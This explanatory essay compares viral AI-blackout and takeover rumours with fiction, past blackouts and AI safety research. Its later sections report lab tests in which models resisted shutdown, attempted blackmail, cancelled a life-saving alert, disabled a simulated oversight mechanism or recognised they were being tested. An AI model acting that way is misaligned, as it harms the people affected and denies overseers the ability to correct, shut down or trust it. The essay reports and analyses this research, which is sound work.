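# Stories of AI takeover and power-grid sabotage: how they spread and how they compare with AI safety research

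## What the stories claim and what a reader needs to know first

Stories in which artificial intelligence (AI) seizes or cuts off the electricity supply reach many people before any research on the risks of AI does. They are a kind of takeover story, a popular account in which an AI system gains control over people or what they depend on. In one such story, which spread on TikTok in November 2026 alongside a rumour of a global blackout on the 17th, an AI has escaped human control and is preparing to black out the world for three days. Red Uno's *¿Apagón mundial de 72 horas por una IA?* (2026), an article from a Bolivian broadcaster, reported that a single video had more than 17 million views and found no evidence that any AI had escaped.

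The plot varies between tellings. Mediafax's *Blackout pe 17 noiembrie* (2026) and Red Uno both describe a version in which people switch off the electricity themselves because nothing else will stop the runaway AI. The Hindustan Times' *‘Blackout’ conspiracy theories spread amid planned emergency alert system test across US* (2026) quotes a message in which hackers break into everything online and the internet stays down for three months while "an advanced AI system fixes vulnerabilities across the network".

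A one-line summary of any of these stories, such as "AI is coming for the power", could mean that AI takes electricity for itself, that AI cuts electricity to disable people, that people use AI to attack the power grid, or that someone stages a crisis and blames AI.

### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

The claim that AI takes electricity for itself is about consumption and does not require a machine with a plan. At the NATO summit in Ankara on 8 July 2026, Donald Trump said that the AI industry needs "more energy than the entire country produces right now". PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, compared the statement with projected electricity demand, which is the right kind of test. The relevant evidence is meter readings, the number and size of data centres (the buildings that house the computers) and forecasts of supply. Sometimes the same claim is presented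 as sabotage. Trading Tips' *The Lights Are About to Go Out Again*, an investor newsletter, adds in its headline that this time "It's AI's Fault", but its argument is about load, meaning the demand that customers place on the grid. A utility's figures for peak demand and spare capacity could support or refute that argument, but evidence about how AI systems behave could not.

A grid sabotage story, in which AI deliberately cuts the power, needs evidence that a particular AI system has a route to the switches on particular equipment, can use them, and behaves in a way that would lead it to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, lists much the same conditions for AI escaping human control in general: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. A blackout alone doesn't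 establish any of these conditions, since storms and worn-out parts also cause blackouts. A post on Energy Central, a forum for the power industry, illustrates a possible route to the switches with the example of an AI agent in charge of a system that can de-energise a line in an emergency. The post raises the concern that nobody could determine beforehand whether such an agent would take a rogue action that damages the grid.

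Gazzetta.gr's *Παγκόσμιο blackout λόγω AI στις 17 Νοεμβρίου* (2026) collects versions of the November rumour in which an AI-assisted cyberattack brings down the internet or the grid. People supply the motive in these versions, and the Greek site treats AI systems acting without direct human intervention as a separate danger. Investigators of an AI-assisted attack would need to find out who broke in, how far they got, whether customers lost power and how much the AI contributed. If the same attackers could have done the same damage with older tools, the attack is real but the story overstates AI's role.

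The staged-crisis claim is that governments or companies plan to cause or invent a disaster and blame it on AI. In *AI Psyop Incoming?*, the blogger aghostinthemachine writes that the ruling class intends to create a crisis "using AI as cover" and has emergency legislation waiting. Evidence for this would concern what people did, such as orders, payments, drafts of the law, or testimony from someone at the meeting. The blogger offers none. He or she treats public warnings about AI as announcements of the plot, so each new warning counts in the claim's favour, as would a real outage caused by AI. It is unclear what observation would count against it.

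A single video may move between all four claims within a minute, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A steep rise in data-centre electricity demand does not make any AI system more likely to open a switch on the grid, and proof of an AI-assisted break-in at a utility would not show that a government had planned it.

### How a power grid works

A power grid consists of the generators, lines, substations and control rooms that deliver electricity. At a substation, transformers change the voltage and switches connect one line to another. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. electric system is made up of interconnections and balancing authorities* (2016) reported more than 7,300 power plants, nearly 160,000 miles of high-voltage line and 145 million customers in the United States.

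Lines and transformers store no useful amount of electricity, so the supply from power plants has to match customers' demand at every moment. Operators can monitor the balance through the frequency of the alternating current, which is 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, because the generators slow down, and rises when supply exceeds demand. If it moves too far in either direction, equipment starts to disconnect automatically. Much of the balancing is automatic, but people still play a large part, and Brown University's *Understanding the US Electric Grid* (2026) describes the grid as "still manually operated" for this purpose. Operators also keep spare generating capacity, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How the Electricity Grid Works* calls the reserve margin, to cover forecasting errors and unexpected power plant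 shutdowns.

The world has no single power grid. Even the 48 contiguous American states have three main systems, an eastern, a western and a Texan one, which run largely independently and pass only limited amounts of power to each other. Within them, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, organisations called balancing authorities each keep supply and demand matched in their own area. There are 36 in the eastern system, 37 in the western and one in Texas. Alaska has several smaller systems and Hawaii's islands have their own, according to the agency's *Energy in Brief*. Expreso's *¿Qué predijo la IA sobre un posible apagón global*, an Ecuadorian newspaper article about an earlier blackout prophecy, cites energy experts who consider a worldwide outage extremely improbable because the world's grids are separate. A single failure can't spread across the planet because no power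 lines connect places such as Texas and Japan. Many separate failures on the same day would remain possible in principle, but they would need many separate causes or a weakness shared by the equipment in all those places.

Faults can spread within a single system, and protective equipment plays a part in this. A protective relay measures current, voltage or frequency at one point. When the reading leaves its permitted range, the relay signals a circuit breaker, a heavy switch, to open and isolate the line or machine. This protects the hardware from damage. Operators can close a breaker again within minutes if conditions allow, but a burnt-out large transformer may take many months to replace.

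Suppose three identical lines bring 240 megawatts into a city, 80 on each, and each can safely carry 100. A tree falls on one line and its breaker opens. The power shifts to the other two lines, which now carry 120 each, so their breakers open too and the city goes dark. Engineers call this a cascade. If the city had been drawing 180 megawatts, the two remaining lines would have carried 90 each and the lights would have stayed on. Operators therefore try to run the grid so that it can lose any one major line or power plant and keep the rest within their limits. The danger comes when several things fail close together, or when operators do not know how near the grid is to its limits.

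Grid operators sometimes cut power to customers on purpose, so a deliberate cut is not a sign of sabotage. If supply falls well short of demand, they or their automatic equipment disconnect some districts to keep the rest of the system running.

All this switching depends on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and turbines. These computers collect measurements from substations and send commands back. Utilities try to keep them separate from the office computers that handle email and bills. An intruder who reads a power company's email has done harm, but to open a breaker he would still have to get into the operational systems and learn how to send commands to the equipment. News that hackers have "hit a power company" could mean they reached either kind of system.

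### Models, agents, tests and incidents

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as a paragraph or a forecast. Most current models learned to do this from large amounts of data, without programmers writing out the rules. A chatbot is a model with an interface and perhaps some filters. If someone asks it why a substation failed, it writes an answer and takes no further action.

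An AI agent takes a series of actions with software tools instead of only answering questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from the Singapore AI Safety Institute with more than 100 contributors, adds that an agent can make plans, adapt to uncertain results and hand tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. Given the same question about the substation, an agent might open the fault records, run a calculation on them and email the engineer on duty.

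Whether it could also operate a switch depends on what people have connected it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes between how critical the surrounding systems are (energy grids are one of its examples), which channels the AI can reach, and which actions it has authority to take. An agent that summarises weather data for a utility and an agent that can send commands to a substation may run on the same model, so knowing that a power company uses AI is not enough to judge the risk.

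Much of what people hear about alarming AI behaviour comes from laboratory tests, in which researchers set up a situation to see what an AI system might do. They may invent the company, the emails and the threat of shutdown. In one trial that the report describes, a model told to reach its goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism. This result shows that the model can behave this way in that setting, but not how often it would in ordinary use. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) therefore ask whether each test measures what it claims to measure and whether its result holds outside the experiment. A test can also make a model look safer than it is, since some models can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

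An incident is an event in which an AI system affected real people or real computers without permission. A test can become an incident if the agent being tested alters a computer outside the test without its owner's permission, whatever the testers intended.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Suppose software opens the breakers around a city and the power fails. If criminals used an AI model to get into the control system, this is misuse, which means harm done by people who use AI as a tool. The model may have worked exactly as its users wanted.

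Suppose instead that the utility had put its own AI agent in charge of reducing wear on the equipment, and the agent shut off the power because equipment wears least when it carries no current. That would be misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Misalignment requires no malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A third possibility is plain error, where an agent with the right goal might misread a number and open the wrong breaker.

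Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. None of these cases necessarily meets that definition, because engineers may still be able to disconnect the agent and close the breakers by hand. Uuk and colleagues set the threshold lower, at the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what the system does, so the same phrase in two papers may describe events of very different severity. They also point out that misalignment need not lead to loss of control, because strong enough safeguards may keep a misaligned system in check. The fear is that such a system would work against the safeguards. One argument for that fear is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation.

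Researchers also describe a slower route, called passive loss of control, in which no system resists human control. People hand over one decision after another to software, because it is usually right or because their competitors have done the same, until the decisions are too many and too opaque for anyone to oversee. Operators in a control room could in principle lose oversight this way without any dramatic event, which may be why the scenario is poorly suited to video.

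AI safety research studies how to prevent or limit harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of control. The Singapore AI Safety Institute divides the technical work into assessing risks, building systems that do what people intend, monitoring and intervening in systems once they are running, and preparing society for failures that still occur. The last area includes finding faster ways to fix software weaknesses in critical infrastructure such as the power grid.

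## Where the stories come from: machine rebellion in fiction and older fears of blackout

Fiction about machines that replace their makers is about a century older than AI safety research. Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist, set out much of the argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed on 13 June 1863. He applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, published less than four years earlier, to watches and steam engines. Machines improved much faster than animals, he wrote, and people kept giving them more "self-regulating, self-acting power", so "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

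Butler's machines gain the upper hand without rebelling, because more and more people spend their lives tending them. They need people to feed and repair them and to build their offspring, and he expected them to treat people about as kindly as people treat horses and dogs. The letter ends with a satirical call for "war to the death" against every machine. Butler added that if people found this impossible, they had already lost, so any reader who refuses to destroy the machines confirms his point.

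Butler expanded the letter in 1865 and then worked the idea into his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In the novel, a professor's book on the danger persuades the country to destroy all machinery introduced in the previous 271 years, a cutoff the citizens reach "after a series of compromises".

### Machines and the power station

E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) adds a worldwide blackout. People live alone in underground cells, and the Machine brings them air, light, food, music and conversation. It breaks down from wear, not from a plan of its own or an attack, and by then "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". The music develops a gasping noise and the bath water begins to stink, but people get used to both. When beds fail to appear one night all over the world, people say "Some one is meddling with the Machine" and suspect that the culprit wants to make himself king.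 The committee in charge of repairs then admits that its own equipment needs repair. Later the communication system fails everywhere without warning, and the lights fade everywhere because the world's only power station, in France, is failing.

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), artificial workers called robots rise against humanity and capture the electricity supply. The play introduced the word "robot", which Čapek credited to his brother Josef. In the English text performed in New York in 1922, the last managers of the robot factory are besieged in a house. Their last weapon is electricity, and they have run a cable to the garden railing so they can put 1,200 volts through it. A table lamp shows them whether their own people still hold the power station. The railing kills five robots, and then the company's business manager, who has gone out to bribe the besiegers with half a billion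 in banknotes. Moments later the lamp goes out, someone shouts "The electric works have fallen!" and the robots storm the house.

During the siege the managers argue about who is to blame. One of them had secretly altered a few hundred robots to make them more human, but the business manager calculates that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones and rejects the alterations as the cause. He blames the number of robots, and he blames customers for that number because "it's the demand that controls the output". According to a guide at Seton Hill University, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, Paul Selver merged two robot characters in his English translation and considerably toned down the ending.

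### The off switch

Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), a story barely a page long, is about a machine that people can't switch off. Engineers connect the computers of 96 billion planets, throw the switch and ask whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," the machine replies. A man leaps for the switch, and lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut. Brown gave the machine no motive, but the later thesis of instrumental convergence explains why a machine could resist being switched off without pride or malice.

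Scientists read this literature and sometimes cited it. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk for the BBC radio programme The '51 Society, the British mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing supposed that machines could one day think. They would not die, they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*. Turing was presenting as a forecast what Butler had written as a joke about Darwin. In another BBC talk that year, "Can Digital Computers Think?", Turing said that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but that humans would still feel greatly humbled as a species.

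Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worried more about the instructions people give machines. His 1960 essay in *Science*, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", uses the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water exactly as ordered until the house floods. Wiener argued that if a machine acts too fast for people to step in, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

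Five years later I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, considered a machine that could outdo people at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that so few people made this point outside science fiction, and thought science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. He later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

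Like Wiener's and Good's arguments, D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus* doesn't depend on a machine that hates people. Most references date the film version to 1970, though SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* gives 1969. The United States hands its defence network to a supercomputer. As Moria Reviews' *Colossus* retells the plot, the builders seal the machine in an impenetrable bunker, which leaves them unable to switch it off. The computer demands a line to its Soviet counterpart, and the two machines soon exchange ideas that no human can follow. When the American president has the line cut, the machines fire nuclear missiles, and afterwards they rule humanity by threat, for its own good. An essay hosted by the University of Southern California, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, calls the film a "technological anxiety film" whose nightmare would hardly have seemed close in 1970.

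*The Terminator* (1984) returned to the machine as an enemy. Its defence network, Skynet, decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. In the 1991 sequel, Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997. Its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it launches the missiles.

*The Matrix* (1999) reverses the dependence by making machines rely on people for energy. In its backstory, people blacken the sky to deprive solar-powered machines of sunlight, and the machines respond by farming people for their heat and electricity. A resting adult gives off roughly 100 watts, so even with perfect conversion, a 100-megawatt data centre would need a million people. The machines would gain no energy overall, because they would have to put at least as much into feeding the people as they got out. The film also gives the machines nuclear fusion, so they wouldn't need people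 anyway. The decision to blacken the sky still resembles one version of the November 2026 rumour, in which people desperate to stop an AI cut off their own electricity.

### The Year 2000 problem

Most fears of blackout have had nothing to do with thinking machines. In the 1990s, people feared that a date error in software would cause blackouts. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so software might read 00 as 1900 instead of 2000. A maintenance program that subtracted the year of the last service, 98, from 00 would calculate that minus 98 years had passed. It might then stop, raise an alarm or continue with the wrong result.

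Nobody knew in advance how much equipment had such a fault, so predictions varied. Gary North, an American writer with a following among Christian survivalists, expected the power grid to fail and society to collapse as a result. In early 1999, a special committee of the US Senate considered a long nationwide blackout unlikely but thought local and regional outages were possible.

Fixing the Year 2000 bug cost companies and governments worldwide between 300 and 600 billion dollars, the consultancy Gartner estimated. American utilities tested their equipment and held two national drills in 1999. The power stayed on on 1 January 2000, but some computers made errors. The US Naval Observatory's website gave the year as 19100, and, more seriously, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

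People still disagree about what this proved. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that much of the money was wasted, because countries and small firms that had done little came through about as well as those that had done a lot. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who worked on the repairs, maintains that the danger was real and that the work averted it. Those who prepared late could also use fixes that others had already paid for. Quiggin's comparison is evidence against the idea that every unrepaired system would have collapsed, but it can't show what would have happened at an unrepaired American bank or control room, because almost all of them were repaired.

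Whoever is right, engineers could test the claim before the date arrived by setting a computer's clock forward to 31 December 1999 and watching what happened when it ran past midnight. They can't test a rumour this way if it includes a date but doesn't specify a fault.

### Blackout as an attack

After 2000, the best-known blackout stories were about enemy attacks. In William Forstchen's novel *One Second After* (2009), attackers detonate nuclear weapons high above the United States, creating an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that induces damaging currents in power lines and electronics. The book follows a small town in North Carolina through hunger, disease and violence. Within a year, about nine in ten Americans are dead.

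Representative Roscoe Bartlett, who had read the manuscript, cited that death toll at a congressional hearing in July 2008, before the book was published. William Graham, who chaired a government commission on electromagnetic pulse attacks, replied that a basically rural economy could probably support about 30 million people, or a tenth of the population. Campaigners have since quoted the number as though the commission had calculated it, but Graham was responding to the book's plot with a rough judgement about a country without infrastructure.

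In his nonfiction book *Lights Out* (2015), the veteran American television journalist Ted Koppel warned that a cyberattack could leave large parts of the United States without electricity for weeks or months, and that the government had no adequate plan for it. His main worry was the loss of large transformers. Two months after the book was published, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The utilities restored it within hours by sending staff to operate the breakers by hand. The attack confirmed that hackers could cause a blackout, but didn't show that they could cause one lasting months.

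The film *Leave the World Behind* (2023) never confirms who the enemy is. Phones and the internet fail, an oil tanker runs onto a beach, driverless cars pile up on a road, and one character guesses that the plan is to isolate people, confuse them and let them fight each other. Barack and Michelle Obama's company produced the film. When a cargo ship brought down a bridge in Baltimore in March 2024, people on social media claimed that the film had foretold it. Believers call this "predictive programming", the idea that the powerful reveal their plots through entertainment. The blogger aghostinthemachine interprets public warnings about AI in a similar way.

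### Two blackouts without attackers

On 8 November 2009, CBS said on *60 Minutes* that hackers had caused blackouts in Brazil. The largest had affected more than three million people in the state of Espírito Santo over two days in September 2007. CBS relied on unnamed intelligence sources. The idea had been circulating for almost two years, since a CIA official told a conference that cyberattacks had cut power in several cities abroad, which he did not identify.

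Brazilian investigators found that soot had built up on the insulators of a high-voltage line. Insulators hold a live wire away from the steel tower that carries it, and a dirty one can let current run across its surface to the tower, which sets off the protective relays. Brazil's electricity regulator fined the utility, Furnas, for poor maintenance. Officials may have reasons to deny a break-in, but Furnas, facing a fine, would have gained a good deal by blaming hackers. Two days after the broadcast, a much bigger blackout struck Brazil and revived the hacker theory, though the government attributed that blackout to a storm.

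The blackout in Spain and Portugal began at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. In five seconds, Spain lost 15 gigawatts of generation, about 60 per cent of the electricity it was using, and both countries' mainland grids collapsed. Juan Manuel Moreno, the president of Andalusia, said that day that everything pointed to a cyberattack. A message falsely cited CNN as reporting that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had blamed Russia.

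The next day, Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, ruled out a cyberattack, and the Spanish government's report in June found no sign of one. Power plants help to keep voltage from rising too high, but on the day of the blackout too few were doing so in the parts of Spain that needed it. When the voltage rose too high, some plants disconnected to protect themselves. They had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more plants disconnected. Investigators for Europe's grid operators later described the blackout as the continent's first known one from a cascade of this kind.

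It was reasonable to suspect an attack in the first hours, and investigators were right to check. Almost everyone has heard of hackers, so people already had that explanation at noon. The explanation involving voltage control, which few people have heard of, took seven weeks.

### How much fiction shapes expectation

In *Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter* (2018), the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and researchers at the University of Cambridge considered whether fiction shapes what people expect from AI. They warned that popular stories dwell on humanlike robots and extreme futures, which can give people false expectations and draw attention away from problems that AI already causes. They based this mostly on the content of the stories, with little measurement of what audiences took from them.

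Two of the Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, surveyed some 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and paired each common hope about AI with a fear. They paired the hope for dominance, meaning power over enemies, with the fear of an uprising. *Colossus* fits this well, since only a machine strong enough to defend a country could hold it hostage. With Kate Coughlan, they also asked a sample of the British public about eight such visions, and only two raised more excitement than concern. People evidently recognise the stories and react to them, but it is harder to say whether the stories caused the worry.

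In a 2018 study of American attitudes to "killer robots", Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that people who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have increased their opposition, or people who already distrust such weapons may be more drawn to these films.

News editors also show these images to people who didn't seek them out. Sam Shead, a technology reporter at the BBC, has complained that outlets illustrate modest advances in AI with stills from the *Terminator* films. On this evidence, fiction probably affects how people picture a threat more than whether they fear it. People in Brazil and Spain thought of hackers and foreign states, which were in the news, and hardly at all of robots.

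### The parts that recur

Nearly all the stories depend on a single device or site, such as Forster's power station in France, Brown's lever or Jones's bunker. An audience can follow one of these but not several thousand substations. The real blackout in Spain in April 2025 barely crossed the border into France, and France and Morocco then sent power to help Spain restart.

These stories also often give a fixed date, such as Skynet's 29 August or the recent rumour's 17 November. The date adds a precise detail to a claim that may otherwise be vague. The Year 2000 problem may have made such dates more believable, since it was a rare case in which the date itself caused computer faults.

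The idea of a hidden plan also appeals because it seems to match the scale of a blackout affecting millions of people, while soot on an insulator is a disappointing explanation. Forster depicted this in his 1909 story, in which the characters hunt for a would-be king while the equipment rots.

The stories also favour sudden collapse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned of a "good-story bias", a tendency to find a future likely because it would make a good plot, and gradual decline makes a poor one. Forster is again the exception. He described years of bad music and stale air, and came closer than most to what researchers now call passive loss of control. Sudden collapse is realistic, since Spain's grid failed in five seconds, but the stories tend to leave out the repairs. By seven the next morning, Red Eléctrica had restored more than 99 per cent of the country's demand.

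## How a laboratory test or a thought experiment becomes a takeover story

A laboratory result applies to the situation the researchers set up. A headline has room for about a dozen words, so it usually leaves out that setup. People who repeat the headline may add a motive, such as a wish to survive, and later versions may add power stations, phone networks or a date. A finding that a model kept solving maths problems after a shutdown warning can thus become a claim that nobody will be able to unplug AI.

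Few stories go through all of these changes, and journalists are not always the ones who drop the conditions.

### Three older stories

In 2017, Facebook researchers were training two chatbots to bargain over hats, balls and books. They asked the bots for better deals but did not require understandable English, and the bots drifted into strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". This was no surprise, according to eWeek's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, because a post on Facebook's engineering blog had explained that it might happen. The Independent reported that the researchers ended the chats because they wanted bots that could talk to people.

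The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) collected the headlines that followed, including "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI" and "Stopping a Skynet scenario before it begins". The headline writers were right that the bots had stopped using ordinary English and that Facebook had stepped in, but they replaced the mundane reason for stepping in with fear. TheBlaze, an American outlet founded by the radio host Glenn Beck, also wrote in *Facebook shuts down AI robots after they begin speaking their own language* (2017) that the bots seemed to understand each other clearly, which made a flaw in the training look like a private conversation.

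The mistake in the 2023 drone story came from the expert himself, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone that turned on its operator. "We were training it in simulation," he said on stage, according to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023). The society's original summary, which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) copied onto his blog, describes a drone that has to destroy missile sites, but a human gives the final permission. Training has taught the drone to favour destroying the sites, so it attacks the person who keeps refusing.

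On 2 June the society added a notice in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* explained that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military and that the Air Force had never run it. PC Gamer corrected its headline to *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*, but the page's address still contains the old one, about a drone "going rogue". Reporters who wrote of a simulation had repeated Hamilton accurately. The correction does not affect the design problem that Wiener had illustrated with the enchanted broom. A thought experiment can show that such a failure makes sense, but it gives no evidence that any drone has behaved this way.

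The third story was not based on a real test or thought experiment. Linda Moulton Howe, who studies UFOs, told an audience in Los Angeles that four military robots had killed 29 people in a Japanese laboratory. She attributed the claim to an anonymous former US marine. *Murderous AI Robots' Lab Rampage Conspiracy Theory Has Been Dredged Up Again* (Funnell, 2022) describes a version in which one dismantled robot connects to a satellite, learns how to rebuild itself and comes back stronger.

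Czopek (2023), in *Video of robot attacking people is computer-generated parody*, found no evidence of the deaths. A spokesperson for Japan's industry ministry knew of no basis for the claim, and the footage added to Howe's talk came from a comedy production company. Czopek dates the talk to February 2018, while Funnell dates it to February 2017. Howe says in the recording that the killings happened "this week", so when people shared it again in 2022 and 2023, the deaths seemed a few days old.

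### The shutdown test and the "quiet detonation"

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety firm, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had interfered with its own shutdown during a test. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), describes the full study, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. The researchers gave 13 models a series of maths problems, one at a time. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request for a problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

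At that point the models had an unfinished task and no instruction to put the shutdown first. When the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2 per cent when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

A team at Google DeepMind then gave three models clearer instructions in a similar test, and the resistance disappeared, even when the message included a warning that the operators would wipe the model and replace it with a better one. The models also complied every time if the order to shut down came after they had finished the maths. This suggests that they had been trying to complete a job and had no separate drive to survive, though one small test can't rule out a weak one.

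This won't entirely reassure people who worry about instrumental convergence, since that thesis predicts roughly this behaviour: avoiding shutdown in order to finish a task. More encouragingly, a plain instruction overrode the behaviour in most of these models.

Beck devoted part of a radio programme to the test soon after the first reports. "You and I are living right now through a quiet detonation," he told listeners. According to the transcript in The Glenn Beck Program's *Evidence AI is REBELLING against its creators*, he read from a newspaper report, including the maths problems and the shutdown instruction. He also read Palisade's remark that the behaviour would become "significantly more concerning" in systems that operate without human oversight. His audience heard more of the test's conditions than many people who read only the headlines.

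Beck added the infrastructure to the story. Before mentioning the test, he talked about AI's demand for electricity and asked what people would do if a data centre were the size of a city and ran defence systems, the stock market or factories. He then presented the test as a "reality check" for anyone who thought this sounded like science fiction. Afterwards he said that AI might "kill its creator" and that nobody would be able to pull the plug, because the machines would speak a million languages that people could not understand. A test with maths problems provides no evidence about whether engineers could disconnect a data centre. Beck also said that people had already found AIs talking to each other in unknown languages. He named no case, but his own outlet had carried the Facebook story eight years earlier.

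The written version, TheBlaze's *Glenn Beck warns of AI's 'quiet detonation'* (2025), keeps the phrase "controlled experiment" but opens with the claim that AI is developing "a seeming mind of its own". It also states, correctly, that o3 sabotaged the shutdown "even when explicitly instructed to allow itself to be turned off", but a reader would be unlikely to guess that this happened in one run out of fifty in the full study.

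### The blackmail tests

The other famous test of 2025 came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Fortune (2025) reported in May that Claude Opus 4 often turned to blackmail "in a fictional test". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) retells the plot. The model monitors email at an invented company, Summit Bridge, and learns from the messages that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut the model down and is having an affair.

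The researchers had encouraged the model to think about the long-term consequences of its actions and left it only two real options, to accept replacement or attempt blackmail. In June Anthropic published results for 16 models from several developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gave the rates for five of them. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

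Anthropic also built a lethal version, in which the model could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life. Most of the models canceled it when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with his. Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived" and did not think anyone would give a current model such a role.

An unfinished task explains the models' behaviour fairly well in the shutdown test, but less well in the blackmail test. In some runs Anthropic removed the conflict of goals and left only the threat of replacement, and most models still attempted blackmail. The researchers could not tell how much of this came from a tendency towards self-preservation, how much from bad reasoning about the company's interests, and how much from suspicion that the situation was fake.

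People were still passing these results around more than a year later. In August 2026 a user of the forum Free Republic reposted Space Daily's *Claude tried to blackmail its testers in 96% of trials* (2026). The headline presents the real researchers as the target, although the article describes a fictional engineer. In October Alex Mark (2026) promised "4 Real Cases of AI Blackmailing its Creators" in *'BLACKMAILING HUMANS'*, although the page's summary calls them "recent safety tests".

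YAC News' *AI now hacks on its own* (2026) appeared on a news site on 17 November 2026, the day of the rumoured global blackout. The full headline continues "as the world's leading models choose blackmail in tests to avoid being shut down". It includes the words "in tests" but omits the date of the tests, and the present tense "choose" makes the behaviour sound current. The results were 17 months old, unless the writers had a newer test in mind.

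The headline also links the tests to a separate automated hacking system that Google had reported the day before. Someone who reads only the headline may conclude that the hacking system has the motive seen in the blackmail test, but the article's introduction traces every documented intrusion to a human who "built, paid for and aimed the system".

### What later models do

The word "choose" was out of date, at least for Claude. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has resorted to blackmail in this test.

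A perfect score is hard to interpret. According to the developers' notes on Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, the model often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to show what it would do in a real emergency. A model that learns to pass one kind of test may also still behave badly elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero after training on similar scenarios, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than later models did. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks can't yet rule out "catastrophic autonomous action" by Claude.

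In a May 2026 post on X, the company blamed the original behaviour on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Palat quotes the post in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Space Daily turned this into "too much science fiction", which is narrower, since internet text also includes news, forum arguments and perhaps safety research itself.

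When Anthropic trained a model on descriptions of the character it wanted and on fiction about AIs that behave well, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. This shows that such texts can change a model's behaviour, but not which texts caused the blackmail. If Anthropic is right about the cause, takeover stories helped to produce the behaviour that journalists then reported as a new takeover story.

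### From a paper about competition to 9 June 2027

A story that spread in Thailand in 2026 has specific details that the laboratory tests lack. In the story, three billion phones ring at once on 9 June 2027 and show the message "goodbye", the internet shuts down worldwide, and 47 billion AIs are at large. The story attributes all this to the work of Dan Hendrycks, a well-known American AI safety researcher.

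The Thai news site MGR Online checked the story in July 2026. Hendrycks did publish a paper in 2023, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, but the date, the phones, the message and the 47 billion AIs are not in it. Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and states using AIs may favour AIs that seek power, deceive people or serve themselves over AIs that safety measures hold back. None of these AIs has to be evil. The argument is close to what Butler wrote about steam engines in 1863, and the process would probably take years, as in Butler's version.

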